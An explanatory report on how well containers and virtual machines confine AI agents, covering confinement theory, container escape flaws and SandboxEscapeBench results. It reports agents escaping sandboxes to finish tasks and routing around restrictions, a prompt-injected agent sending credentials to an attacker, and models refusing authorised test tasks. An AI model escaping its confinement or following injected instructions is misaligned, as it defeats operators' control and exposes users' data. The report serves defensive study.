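# Can containers and GPU sharing safely confine autonomous AI agents?

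## What does it mean to confine an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run programs, edit files and look things up on the web, as well as answer questions. Code that the model writes as it works can do harm, by mistake or otherwise, so developers often run it in a sandbox, an environment meant to limit what the code can read, change or contact. The purpose of the sandbox is to confine the agent, which means keeping its effects and communications within what its operator allowed.

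Many users seem not to follow the advice. In an informal survey of 68 users of coding agents, fewer than 40% ran their agents in a sandbox (Prasakis, 2026, *SideKernel*). The respondents came mostly from one university and the author's own contacts, so the figure is only weak evidence about users in general.

### One command, from the model to the hardware

Suppose a user asks an agent why a program is slow. The model, running on its provider's servers, outputs text containing a proposed shell command (a typed instruction to an operating system), such as one that lists the largest files in a folder. A harness, the ordinary software that connects a model to its tools, extracts the command and runs it inside the sandbox. It then sends the command's output back to the model, which generates the next command.

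The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built its evaluation framework Inspect on this pattern. According to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. The framework's manual page, UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, specifies that the main evaluation process handles the model's request to use a tool, and that only the tool's work, such as running a shell command, happens inside the sandbox.

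In this arrangement, the code the model writes runs inside the sandbox, while the model itself runs outside it. An escape means that this code has read, written or run something beyond a boundary, not that the model has moved. Some products have placed the sandbox boundary elsewhere. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the company first ran the whole loop of its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, inside the sandbox. It later moved the loop out, leaving only code execution inside, because any failure while the sandbox was starting made the product unusable.

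An attacker usually has to find a way to run code on a target machine. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) points out that for an agent, code execution is "granted by design rather than obtained through exploitation". Confinement therefore depends on the layers beneath the code, which determine what it can reach next.

A process is a running program. On its own, it can compute with the memory it has and do little else. To open a file, send data over a network or start another process, it must make a system call, a request to the kernel, which is the core of the operating system and controls the hardware. Every useful program makes system calls constantly. Attackers also usually get in through them, because a kernel is a very large program, and a mistake in how it handles an unusual request can give the requesting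 process the kernel's own powers. *Security Model*, part of the documentation for gVisor, a widely used open-source sandbox, uses "attack surface" to mean all the ways a malicious program can interact with the rest of the system, and ranks bugs reached through system calls as the most common kind of exploit.

A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the machine. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) explains that the container brings the files its application needs, and the kernel of the host, the machine on which it runs, supplies everything else. Two containers on one host therefore send their system calls to the same kernel. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, with the processor's help. A system call made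 inside a virtual machine goes to that machine's own kernel, and code must still get past the hypervisor to reach the host.

The layers form a stack. The agent's shell command runs as a process at the top, above the virtual machine's kernel, then the hypervisor and the host's kernel, and finally the hardware (processor, memory, disks, network card and perhaps a GPU). Without the virtual machine, the process runs directly on the host's kernel, and only the container's restrictions separate them. Other stacks usually share the same hardware, since cloud providers rent one machine to several customers at once. Each of these users or workloads is called a tenant.

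*Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a 2026 design for running agents on server clusters, warns that with a shared kernel, one kernel vulnerability is enough for an agent to escape. Marchand and colleagues report that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view, recommending a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with containers inside it as a further layer.

### Lampson's confinement problem

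Butler Lampson named the confinement problem half a century before AI agents, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973). He imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, for instance one that processes confidential accounts. Designers already knew how to stop such a program from reading files the customer had not given it. Lampson worried that the program might secretly pass its owner the data it needed to do its job. Unlike bad results, such a leak generally leaves the customer with no evidence.

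Lampson listed several ways a program could leak data to its owner. It could store the data until its owner next called it, write the data to a file the owner can read, or send the owner a message. It could encode a few bits in the bill for its services. It could open and close a file in a pattern, so that another program could read a stream of bits by repeatedly testing whether the file was in use. Or it could vary its load on the machine, and a cooperating program running at the same time could observe the changes in the system's speed.

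Lampson sorted these paths into three kinds. Storage channels are things the system keeps, such as files or locks, that the confined program can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill. Covert channels are those "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the machine.

The simplest remedy is total isolation, which forbids a confined program to call any other program. Lampson dismissed it as impractical because even an ordinary system call can leak information. The workable version lets the program call others that are either confined too or trusted not to leak. For an agent, the trusted programs include the kernel or hypervisor, the harness, and any software that filters network traffic, and a fault in any of them can undo the confinement. AISI, for example, has considered that a sandboxed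 agent might attack Inspect itself by injection and escape through the connection between the harness and the sandbox.

Lampson proposed masking for legitimate and covert channels. The customer, rather than the program, decides what goes into the channel, and the system enforces that decision, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk traffic. Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that, as lecture slides from Purdue University summarise it, operators can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but closing covert channels carries an "unreasonable performance penalty". One idea was to show each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity, but users also have a sense of time from outside the system.

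Lampson's easier alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. Whether that is good enough depends on the secret. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key leaks in under five minutes, while a terabyte would take about 250,000 years.

### Side channels and covert channels

The term "covert channel" is now used more broadly than Lampson used it. It means any path not meant for communication that two cooperating programs use to signal to each other, so the trick with the file counts as one. A side channel is unintended leakage from a victim through timing, contention for a shared component or some other physical effect. The two often use the same hardware, but only a covert channel has a cooperating sender.

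Processors, for example, keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which several programs may share. A program that times its own memory accesses can sometimes work out which parts of the cache another program has been using, and from the pattern recover pieces of that program's encryption key. This is a side channel, because the second program leaks the information unintentionally. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) presents a design that shields an agent's virtual machine from the host but leaves a covert channel open. An agent colluding with the host could still encode data in the values or timing of its requests to simulated devices.

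A victim can protect itself against some side channels, for instance by using encryption code whose timing does not depend on the key. This does not help when the sender is hostile, so somebody has to restrict the shared resource itself. Software sandboxes seldom do this. According to the introduction to gVisor, programs inside it can use the processor with few restrictions, and protection against such attacks has to come from the host's kernel or the hardware.

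### Three tests for a sandbox

"Is it secure?" is too vague a question to put to a container, a virtual machine or a shared GPU. Three narrower ones cover most of what an operator has to fear:

- The host test: can the agent take over the host?
- The neighbour test: can it read or alter the work of another tenant?
- The outward test: can it communicate outward beyond what the operator allowed?

Others divide the problem in similar ways. Prasakis separates a "south" boundary, between the sandbox and its host, from a "north" boundary, between the sandbox and every other machine. AISI's protocol grades host and network isolation, and adds a third category for the tools a model gets. Neither treats neighbours, the other workloads on the same host, as a separate category, which is reasonable on a developer's laptop but less so on a rented server.

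A sandbox can pass the host test and fail the outward one, as in a case Anthropic describes from Claude Cowork. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outside party reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account at Anthropic. The traffic filter allowed the upload because the destination was on the approved list, and nobody had touched the hypervisor. In Lampson's terms, the data left by a legitimate channel, and the repair was a kind of masking. A new filter passes only requests that carry the virtual machine's own credential.

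The neighbour test can also fail on its own. L1 terminal fault, a flaw in Intel processors made public in 2018, could let a program in one virtual machine read data belonging to another virtual machine running on the same processor core at the same time. The attacker gains no control of the host and needs no network. According to gVisor, a virtual machine that is working normally does not mitigate this, so operators had to keep different tenants off the same core.

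Failing the host test is worse, because it usually drags the other two down with it. Whoever controls the host's kernel can ordinarily read the memory of every tenant above it and use the host's own network connection. (Confidential computing, which protects a workload from the machine's own operator, is an attempt to break that link.)

### Accident, shortcut and intent

Agents reach the limits of a sandbox for different reasons. One may do so by accident, for example by deleting what look like its own temporary files from a folder that belongs to the host. Another may probe the sandbox because it blocks the task, for example by looking for another route to the network after a download fails. Anthropic reports that it has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task. It adds that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected paths,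 "often by routing around restrictions nobody thought to write down". An agent may also aim to escape, either because an attacker instructed it to or because its training went wrong. Such an agent has reason to hide what it does and wait for a good opportunity.

Designers of recent sandboxes mostly plan for all three rather than treating the last as speculative. Prasakis calls the reason an agent turns hostile "immaterial" and assumes an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox. Abdollahi and colleagues, writing after the agent break-outs of 2026, assume that the agent controls even the kernel of its own virtual machine.

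They are right, I think most security engineers would say, for a plain reason: the same hole serves all three agents equally well.

 

An operator can rarely know an agent's motive in advance, and a harmless agent can pick up harmful instructions from something it reads partway through a job. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving the company's coding agent, Claude, a prompt that mixed routine setup steps with an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. It was doing what its user appeared to want, not trying to escape. Limits on outgoing traffic and on which files it could read would have stopped it whatever the reason, and Anthropic concludes that only such limits work in a case like this.

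Motive still affects how often an agent tries to get past its confinement. Better training can reduce that frequency, and an operator can reasonably consider it when deciding how much access to grant. Motive also matters for covert channels, which need an accomplice at the other end and are of no use to an agent that only wants its download to finish. But the strength of the confinement must be judged against what the agent can do and how long it can keep trying, not how often it is likely to try.

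An agent that keeps trying to escape may well succeed even if each attempt is unlikely to work. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt, an agent that tries a thousand times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. If the boundary has no flaw within the agent's reach, repetition doesn't help, and if the agent learns from each failure, the formula underestimates its chance of success.

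Ordinary cloud computing practices fit this problem poorly. Cloud providers expect hostile tenants, and Anthropic notes that standard isolation software has withstood well-resourced attackers for far longer than agents have existed. But human attackers are scarce and expensive, get tired, and risk losing their accounts or being prosecuted. An agent's attempts are cheap, and an operator can run a thousand copies in parallel. The weeks of tedious searching a specialist would need to find a weakness therefore offer little protection against agents.

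Cloud providers also concentrate on the host and neighbour tests. Customers may normally send their own data wherever they like, so a provider has little reason to police every outgoing connection and even less to look for covert channels. An agent's operator has to care about both and add the controls that cloud providers leave out.

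## How do containers separate programs, and how have they been escaped?

A Linux container is an ordinary group of processes to which the kernel applies half a dozen separate restrictions. The kernel has no single object called a container. Most of the restrictions are older than Docker, the product that made containers popular after 2013. A small program called the container runtime sets up these restrictions through the kernel and then starts the application. The most common runtime is runc, used by Docker and most installations of Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines.

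### The parts of a container

Namespaces determine what a process can see. If an agent in a container lists the running programs, it sees only a handful, numbered from 1, even if the host is running thousands. Other namespaces give the container its own file tree, network interfaces and host name. A process can't easily attack a file it can't name. But the system clock and many kernel settings have no namespace, so every container sees the same ones. A separate network namespace doesn't limit outbound traffic either, since Docker connects its containers to the internet by default.

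Control groups limit how much memory and processor time a container may use and how many processes it may start, so one runaway program can't use up the resources other containers need. They don't keep a container's data secret, because containers on the same processor still share its caches, which can leak information.

Linux capabilities divide the powers of root, the administrator account, into about forty parts, such as changing network settings or loading new code into the kernel. Before this division, Unix systems traditionally distinguished only between root, for whom the kernel waives most checks, and everyone else. Docker leaves the root user inside a container about fourteen capabilities. Some capabilities grant much more power than others, and one is so broad that a process holding it is close to full root.

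A system-call filter (seccomp, in Linux) rejects whole types of request before the kernel acts on them. Docker's default filter blocks around 44 of the more than 300 system calls. Such a filter checks which call a process makes and any simple arguments, but it can't follow a reference to data elsewhere in memory, so it usually can't tell a harmless request from a malicious one of the same type.

Under mandatory access control, the host's administrator writes rules that apply even to root. AppArmor and SELinux are the two common systems. Either can still stop a process that has reached a host file from writing to it.

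User namespaces map user IDs inside a container to different ones on the host. A process can run as root inside the container but as an unprivileged user on the host, so it has few privileges if it escapes. Docker leaves this mapping off by default.

One kernel enforces all six restrictions. Whittaker (2026) writes in *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives* that the kernel "remains underneath all of those mechanisms". An attacker who gains control of the kernel from inside a container can remove the restrictions instead of getting around them one at a time.

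Programs escape from containers for one of three reasons: an operator has switched off a restriction, the runtime has set one up incorrectly, or the kernel has a flaw.

### Misconfiguration

Docker's privileged mode gives a container every Linux capability and access to the host's devices, and it removes the system-call filter. The mode is meant for containers that manage hardware or other containers, but people also use it because something didn't work without it.

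An exposed container-control socket has much the same effect. Programs use this local connection to tell Docker, or the container manager beneath it, to start and stop containers. Anyone who can use it can start a new container with whatever access to the host they choose. The threat model of containerd, the manager that Docker and many Kubernetes systems run on, treats access to the socket as equivalent to root and whatever an authorised caller does with it as intended behaviour. The only remedy is therefore to keep the socket out of the container.

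The third common mistake is to mount a host folder inside the container with write permission. Some sharing is unavoidable, since a coding agent has to edit the user's project. But if the folder also contains saved passwords, or scripts that the host will later run, the agent can read the passwords or change what the scripts do outside the container.

Shocker, a demonstration program that Sebastian Krahmer published in June 2014, exploited a mistake in Docker's default settings. Early versions of Docker removed a list of dangerous capabilities from containers and left the rest. One that remained let root inside a container bypass the file tree its namespace showed and read files on the host. Docker 1.0, released the same month, instead removed every capability except those on a short approved list.

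*Containers as the Quantum Leap in Software Development* (2025) summarises a mapping study, a broad sorting of the research literature, which found that configuration flaws are the main cause of risk in container systems. Marchand and colleagues rate privileged containers, writable host folders and exposed Docker controls among the easiest ways to escape, requiring less than half an hour from a security professional. They add that such settings are typical of developer tools, improvised test harnesses and early agent prototypes. However, an operator can find and remove all three in an afternoon.

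### Flaws in the runtime

A container runtime runs with the host's root privileges and has to build the container's environment from files that the container's creator may control. Most runc escapes exploit moments when this setup is only partly finished.

In February 2019, runc's maintainers disclosed CVE-2019-5736, a flaw that let a program in a container overwrite the runc program on the host. The next time anyone used runc, the attacker's code ran as root on the host. The attacker needed to be root inside the container, and someone had to start a container from a malicious image (the packaged files a container starts from) or open a new session in a container the attacker already controlled. The attack was blocked if a user namespace kept the host's root account out of the container. The fix made runc work from a protected copy of itself.

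CVE-2024-21626, disclosed in January 2024, was a simpler mistake. While starting a container, runc left open a reference to a folder on the host, so a container with suitable settings could start inside the host's file system. An attacker needed a malicious image or control over how a container or a new session started. Versions up to 1.1.11 had the flaw, and 1.1.12 fixed it. A change that the maintainers had made in response to an earlier runc escape helped make the flaw possible.

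Three more followed in November 2025. runc protects the host by hiding or locking certain control files, through which a privileged process can change the kernel's behaviour. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, describes three ways in which an attacker could trick runc into exposing those files or writing to the wrong one, and so get from the container to full control of the host:

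- CVE-2025-31133 abused the way runc covers up files that a container shouldn't see, and affected every known version.
- CVE-2025-52565 did much the same through the container's console, in versions from 1.0.0-rc3 on.
- CVE-2025-52881 redirected runc's own writes. It could also stop runc from applying AppArmor or SELinux labels, which cancelled those systems' partial protection against the first two.

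All three flaws required the attacker to start containers with custom mount settings, so code already running in a container with ordinary settings couldn't exploit them by itself. An operator who never ran untrusted images would have been safe. That is harder to ensure with a coding agent that builds images, because build files can also contain custom mount settings. runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 fixed the flaws with more than 20 patches.

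Sarai, one of runc's maintainers, says the maintainers had known that the third kind of attack was possible, had discussed it at conferences, and were still working on a thorough defence when other researchers reported it. Sarai calls the bugs "very easy-to-make logic flaws" and says two other runtimes, youki and crun, seemed to share them. LXC had similar bugs, but its developers did not count them as security issues because they consider any container without a user namespace fundamentally insecure.

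The publicly recorded runtime flaw of 2026 is milder. According to Docker's advisory *CVE-2026-41579*, a malicious image could make runc delete files with one particular name on the host or create a fixed set of links there. Docker was immune because it places a read-only layer over the affected folder. Podman and containerd don't add this layer. Software that plugs into the runtime, such as NVIDIA's GPU software, has had serious flaws of its own.

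### Flaws in the kernel

Escapes through kernel flaws depend much less on what the operator does. Dirty COW, a flaw made public in October 2016, had been in Linux since 2007. Linux lets processes share one copy of a piece of memory until one of them writes to it, then gives that process a private copy. A timing error let an unprivileged process write to the shared copy instead. Researchers soon showed that code in a container could use this to alter memory that the host's own programs ran from, and so become root on the host. The attacker only needed to be able to run a program, which an agent can do from the start. Kernel updates fixed the flaw the same month.

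Dirty Pipe, disclosed in March 2022, exploited a similar weakness. The kernel keeps recently used files in memory, in the page cache, and the host and all its containers share the same copy. The flaw let a process overwrite the cached copy of a file it was only allowed to read. A container could therefore change a program that other containers or the host would run next. The flaw affected kernels from version 5.8 and was fixed in Linux 5.16.11, 5.15.25 and 5.10.102.

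CVE-2022-0492, a kernel flaw from February 2022, shows how well hardening can work. An older version of control groups lets an administrator name a program for the kernel to run with full powers on the host. The kernel failed to check that the process naming the program was the host's administrator. However, the flaw allowed escape to the host only from containers without the default system-call filter, AppArmor or SELinux. Some containers had none of these protections, partly because Kubernetes left the filter off by default. Field Effect's *Linux container escape flaw exploited* (2026) notes that on 2 June 2026, more than four years after the fix, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of those known to be exploited. It also warns operators not to rely on a kernel's version number to tell whether it is vulnerable, because vendors copy fixes into older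 versions.

Kernel escapes came faster in 2026. Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) appeared at the end of April, and attackers were using it by 30 April. UCLA (2026) traced it to a 2017 optimisation of the kernel's cryptographic interface. Like Dirty Pipe, it let an ordinary user alter programs in the page cache, so a program in a container could reach the host. The files on disk stayed intact, which left investigators little to find. The Hacker News (2026) lists Linux 6.18.22, 6.19.12 and 7.0 as the fixed versions. An engineer at Red Hat (2026) tried to break out of a container on OpenShift, the company's container platform, and concluded that the flaw was exploitable and that a customer's default controls probably wouldn't stop it.

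GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499) followed in July. Krčmář reports in *Chyba GhostLock umožňuje uniknout z kontejneru a získat roota* that it let any logged-in user become root and escape a container. SCTPhantom (CVE-2026-64564) came in August. Antipov (2026) describes it in *18 let v jádre Linux* as an 18-year-old flaw with the same two effects. Gridinsoft's *CVE-2026-53362 Exploited for Linux Container Escape* covers another flaw, which attackers were exploiting and which OpenAI's agents had also used to escape a container in an internal evaluation.

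The best documented of the year's flaws is CVE-2026-80521, described in The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026). It lay in the code that cleans up after Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to exchange data. Under rare timing, the kernel kept using memory it had already released, and an unprivileged process in a container could exploit this to become root on the host. Developers had introduced the error in Linux 6.10 and copied it into two older branches. Docker and Kubernetes allow Unix sockets through their default filters because much ordinary software needs them. Linux 7.2 and 7.1.10 fixed the flaw, but nobody published a workaround for unpatched systems.

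### What the counts measure

*A Container Security Survey* (Jarkas, Ko and colleagues, 2025) catalogues over 200 weaknesses across the container stack, which it divides into hardware, kernel, runtime, orchestration (software such as Kubernetes) and applications. *Threat Modeling and Security Analysis of Containers* (2021) describes an earlier project that collected 223 container-related exploits from a public database. Neither total is a count of escapes. For example, a flaw in a web application counts as a weakness in the stack even if it gives an attacker no access outside the container.

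NanoVMs, which sells an alternative to containers and so has an interest in the result, counted 16 actual container escapes from the start of 2025 to early February 2026. Eight were in runtimes, and others were in tools such as orchestrators. The count ended just before the run of kernel flaws that began with Copy Fail, so someone who read it in February might have worried about runtimes and tools rather than the kernel.

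The Linux kernel project is assigning CVEs much faster than it used to. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's long-term releases, reported in a post on 30 November 2026 that the project had assigned 20,000 CVEs. It had begun assigning its own in February 2024, and took nearly two years to assign the first 10,000 and about one year to assign the next 10,000. Rupture Brief Tech's *Phoronix Reads Greg Kroah-Hartman's Slide as Putting 2026 Linux Kernel Security Fixes* (2026) gives the yearly figures from that post as 2,667 for 2025 and 9,787 for 2026, with a month to go.

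The total of nearly ten thousand CVEs overstates the number of new ways out of a container. noze's *432 Linux kernel CVEs in two days* explains that the project's stated policy is to give almost any fix a number, because almost any bug in a running kernel might help an attacker. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* attributes most of the rise to people searching old code with AI tools, and notes that many of the finds are minor bugs in obscure drivers. Kroah-Hartman went through one batch of 79 vulnerabilities that a model had supposedly found and ended up with 10 real fixes. An operator would want to know how many of the year's CVEs a process in a default container could reach, but nobody seems to have published that number.

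The count can also understate the number of flaws. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the project normally assigns a CVE only once a fix is in a stable release, so the total leaves out flaws that have been found but not fixed, including those known only to attackers.

### Is a patched, hardened container enough?

One can reasonably argue that containers have a bad reputation because of the ones people run carelessly. Misconfigurations are avoidable. Attackers could exploit the runtime flaws only with malicious images, unusual settings or root inside the container, and the filters that ship with Docker stopped CVE-2022-0492. Kroah-Hartman has argued that people who don't update their systems are a bigger problem than the speed of new exploits.

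Hardening removes many of the ways out of a container. A carefully configured container runs its program as an ordinary user, with no capabilities, no way to gain new ones, no control socket and no host folder beyond the one it needs. According to Sarai, either running as an ordinary user or using a user namespace that keeps out the host's root account would have blocked the first two runc flaws of 2025. Hardening also reduces how much of the kernel an attacker can reach. In *LLMs and the kernel security process*, Kroah-Hartman advises operators never to give untrusted users the network administration capability, which exposes a large amount of complicated code.

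Rootless operation goes further by running the runtime under an ordinary account on the host. Sarai recommends it against the third flaw of 2025, because a runtime without root's powers can do little harm when an attacker redirects its writes. An escape through the runtime then gives the attacker control of a single account rather than the whole machine. That is a big improvement on a server where the account was created for the purpose. On a developer's laptop, however, the account may well be the developer's own, and an escaped agent could then reach email, source code and cloud credentials without needing root.

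User namespaces also add risk. Inside a new one, an ordinary process holds capabilities that it lacks outside, and can use them to reach kernel code it otherwise couldn't. Many kernel exploits have begun this way. It is therefore safer to put a container inside a user namespace than to let the code in the container create more user namespaces, which Docker's default filter blocks it from doing. Rootless containers, however, require a host that lets ordinary users create user namespaces.

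These measures do little about a flaw in kernel code that the container has to use. An operator could probably have blocked Copy Fail in advance, because few programs need the kernel's cryptographic interface. But many programs need Unix sockets, and many need the mechanism behind GhostLock, which lets the threads of one program wait for each other. Researchers have built tools that work out which system calls an application makes and block the rest. This suits a web server, which does the same few things repeatedly. An agent may run a compiler, a browser and a database within an hour, so its filter has to allow every system call that any of them needs.

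The kernel behind that filter has over 40 million lines of code. Most of them are drivers and other parts that a given machine never loads, so an attacker can reach less code than the figure suggests. But the rest is still far too large for anyone to check completely. Copy Fail was nine years old when it was found in 2026, and SCTPhantom was eighteen, which suggests that a serious flaw can survive for years in code that thousands of people use and read.

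Patches can be slow to reach operators. For the 2025 runc flaws, the maintainers warned vendors three weeks before disclosure, and Ubuntu's security notice, *USN-7851-1* (2025), is dated 4 November, a day before the public advisory. But Ubuntu took much longer over CVE-2026-80521. DepthFirst, the security firm that found the bug with the help of an AI model, had a working exploit by 24 July and told the kernel's developers on 5 August. They fixed the bug the next day, in public, where anyone could study the change. DepthFirst released its exploit on 22 September, and a day later, 48 days after the fix, Ubuntu still had no patch for any of its three affected long-term releases. In the meantime, an operator running one of them could have installed every update Ubuntu offered and still been open to an escape from container to host. A researcher at OpenAI had also reported the bug independently.

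A new runtime is also easier to install than a new kernel, because changing the kernel usually means restarting the machine and everything on it. After the kernel project published 432 CVEs in two days in July, Jan Schaumann of the network company Akamai suggested updating whole fleets of machines weekly instead of judging each flaw. But SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) reports that he admitted large organisations would struggle to do this because of long testing procedures and contracts. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, has since moved to a two-week update cycle, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026).

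Two weeks is much better than seven, but it can still leave a machine exposed for a substantial part of the year. The five kernel escapes named above became public within one year. If all five affected a machine, each patch took 14 days to arrive, and none of these periods overlapped, the machine would have been open to a known escape for 70 days, about a fifth of the year. At 48 days per patch, it would have been open for 240 days. This is a rough estimate. Real machines would be exposed for less time where a flaw didn't apply or a stricter filter happened to block it, but they would also be exposed before anyone reported the flaw, which the estimate leaves out. Kroah-Hartman's slides put the mean time to exploit a flaw at 63 days in 2018, 5 days in 2024 and minus 7 days in 2026. The negative figure implies that exploitation now tends to begin before disclosure.

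A patched and hardened container is therefore a reasonable barrier against accidents, and against an agent that gives up after a simple escape attempt fails. Against an agent that can find or adapt a kernel exploit, its strength depends on whether the kernel has an exploitable flaw at the time, which the operator can't know. DepthFirst, a firm that makes its money by finding such flaws, concludes that organisations should stop treating containers as a security boundary and give each untrusted workload its own kernel. Its evidence doesn't support going that far for code that nobody has reason to distrust, but the advice is sound for an agent running code that nobody has read on a machine that holds anything valuable.

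## Can AI agents break out of containers?

An agent escapes from a container when the container has an exploitable flaw and the agent manages to use it. Security advisories and patch dates give a rough idea of how often such a flaw is present. SandboxEscapeBench tests how well models can exploit one. Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and AISI planted known flaws in containers and told models to get out. They published the test in March 2026 and later updated it for ICML, a machine-learning conference.

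### How the test works

Each run takes place in a container inside a virtual machine that acts as the host. The virtual machine's file system holds a secret string, the "flag", in a file not normally visible from the container, and a run succeeds only if the model submits exactly that string. Escape in this test therefore means reading a file outside the container. The virtual machine has no known flaws, so a model that gets out of the container should still be confined to the virtual machine.

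The model can run shell commands in the container and submit an answer. It is usually root there and can reach the internet, but it has no search tool. Its instructions describe the job as authorised security work. They state that the model is in a container and give the flag's location on the host, but they don't specify which flaw to look for.

Of the 18 tasks, four concern orchestration, eight the runtime and its settings, and six the kernel. An expert graded each task's difficulty from 1 to 5, mainly by how long a professional familiar with container escapes would need. Two more experts graded the tasks independently, and the three grades for a task never differed by more than two points. Level 1 consists of the common misconfigurations (privileged mode, an exposed Docker socket and a writable host folder), which should take the professional under ten minutes each. Level 3, the largest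 group, has seven tasks, including Shocker, Dirty COW, Dirty Pipe and the runc flaws of 2019 and 2024. The three tasks at level 5 should take one to two hours each. The researchers also wrote a working solution for every task, so all 18 can be solved.

### The first results

In the first round, nine models each had five runs at every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per run. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Smaller models escaped much less often, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 18% and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at 16%.

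Marchand and colleagues give three overall figures for Opus 4.5: 0.49 in the original results, 0.52 in the full table and 56% in the update. Errors cut off 13 of the model's runs, and the figures may differ because those runs were counted differently. This report uses 0.49.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both escaped in every run at levels 1 and 2. Both averaged 0.40 at level 3, and the researchers report no successes at levels 4 and 5. At level 3, both models almost always succeeded with Dirty Pipe, with the file-reading capability behind Shocker and with a capability that lets root load code into the kernel, but they never succeeded with Dirty COW, CVE-2022-0492 or either of the runc flaws. The chance of escape at level 3 therefore depended heavily on which flaw the container had, rather than being 40% for each.

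### More tokens, more escapes

Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Returns therefore diminish, but the early gains are cheap because many runs cost about one dollar.

The trend is an average over all 18 tasks, and individual flaws can behave differently. On the task based on Shocker, successful runs used similar numbers of tokens, which suggests that the exploit takes a minimum amount of work. If so, one long run is more likely to succeed than several short ones. On a task where the container could see the host's processes, the number of tokens used before success varied widely, so repeated short attempts may work better. An operator who sees no escape in a test with a small token budget has learned little about what would happen with a larger one.

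### Hints and refusals

To exploit a flaw, a model must find it and turn it into a working attack. To separate these skills, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 and told the models what kind of flaw the container had, or its CVE number. On budgets below 100,000 tokens, the hint made both models much faster. On larger budgets, it roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on the hard tasks but barely changed GPT-5's. The researchers suspect that GPT-5 learned useful things about its surroundings while searching, and that the hint narrowed its search too early.

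So Opus 4.5, at least, stayed in the container largely because it did not know about the flaw. That ignorance offers little protection outside a test, because a public advisory contains the same information as the hint, and an agent with web search can compare the container's kernel version with recent advisories.

GPT-5.2 scored only 0.27, although it was newer than GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have made it a weaker agent, but say they can't tell without knowing how OpenAI trained it. Their transcripts also support a simpler explanation, that GPT-5.2 often stopped trying. It refused 4 of the 18 tasks in its first reply, and in 92% of the failed runs they examined, it gave up before using all its tokens, sometimes after asking for proof of authorisation. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 kept going until they ran out of tokens.

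A low score can therefore reflect refusal as well as inability. Either may reassure an operator, but refusal is easier to undo, since a different prompt or a malicious instruction in a file might lead the model to attempt an escape. Some models also treated failed escapes as successes. DeepSeek-R1 submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per run, which is why the test accepts only the exact string.

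### Claude Mythos Preview and the updated results

Several stronger models came out within two months of publication. They included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected partners because of its hacking skills. The researchers ran the newer models with up to 100 million tokens per run, forty times the original limit. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each of four newer models escaped.

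| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% |

Mythos Preview attempted each of the 18 tasks five times and solved all of them at least once, a success rate of 100% by task. It succeeded in 76 of the 90 individual runs, or about 84%.

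The per-attempt figure is the better guide for an operator who runs one agent once and would notice a failed attempt, while the at-least-once figure is more useful to someone who runs many copies or lets an agent retry after each failure. But the 100% at-least-once figure is less reliable than it sounds, because Mythos Preview succeeded in only one of five runs on one of the level 4 tasks. A model with a true success rate of 20% on that task would fail all five runs about a third of the time.

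In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, the sandbox had become unresponsive, typically because the model's own exploit had crashed it. The other three models also broke their sandboxes in about half to two thirds of their failures. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would cut the agent off and attract attention. That seems fair as a measure of escape, but crashes also do damage. In 18 of the 75 crashes they recorded, the whole virtual machine stopped responding. On a shared server, a crash of the host's kernel would also stop every other tenant's containers.

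Crashes also make it hard to tell whether larger token budgets keep raising the success rate. Success on the harder tasks levelled off at large budgets, but the researchers call this inconclusive because broken sandboxes account for much of it. The rise from about half to 84% isn't due to better models alone, since the token budget grew at the same time.

The models also did worse on level 4 tasks than on level 5 tasks, which no one would have expected from any of the experts' ratings. Both level 4 tasks involve Kubernetes, and the other raters put them at 3 or 4. Estimates of human effort are evidently a poor guide to which flaws models will struggle to exploit.

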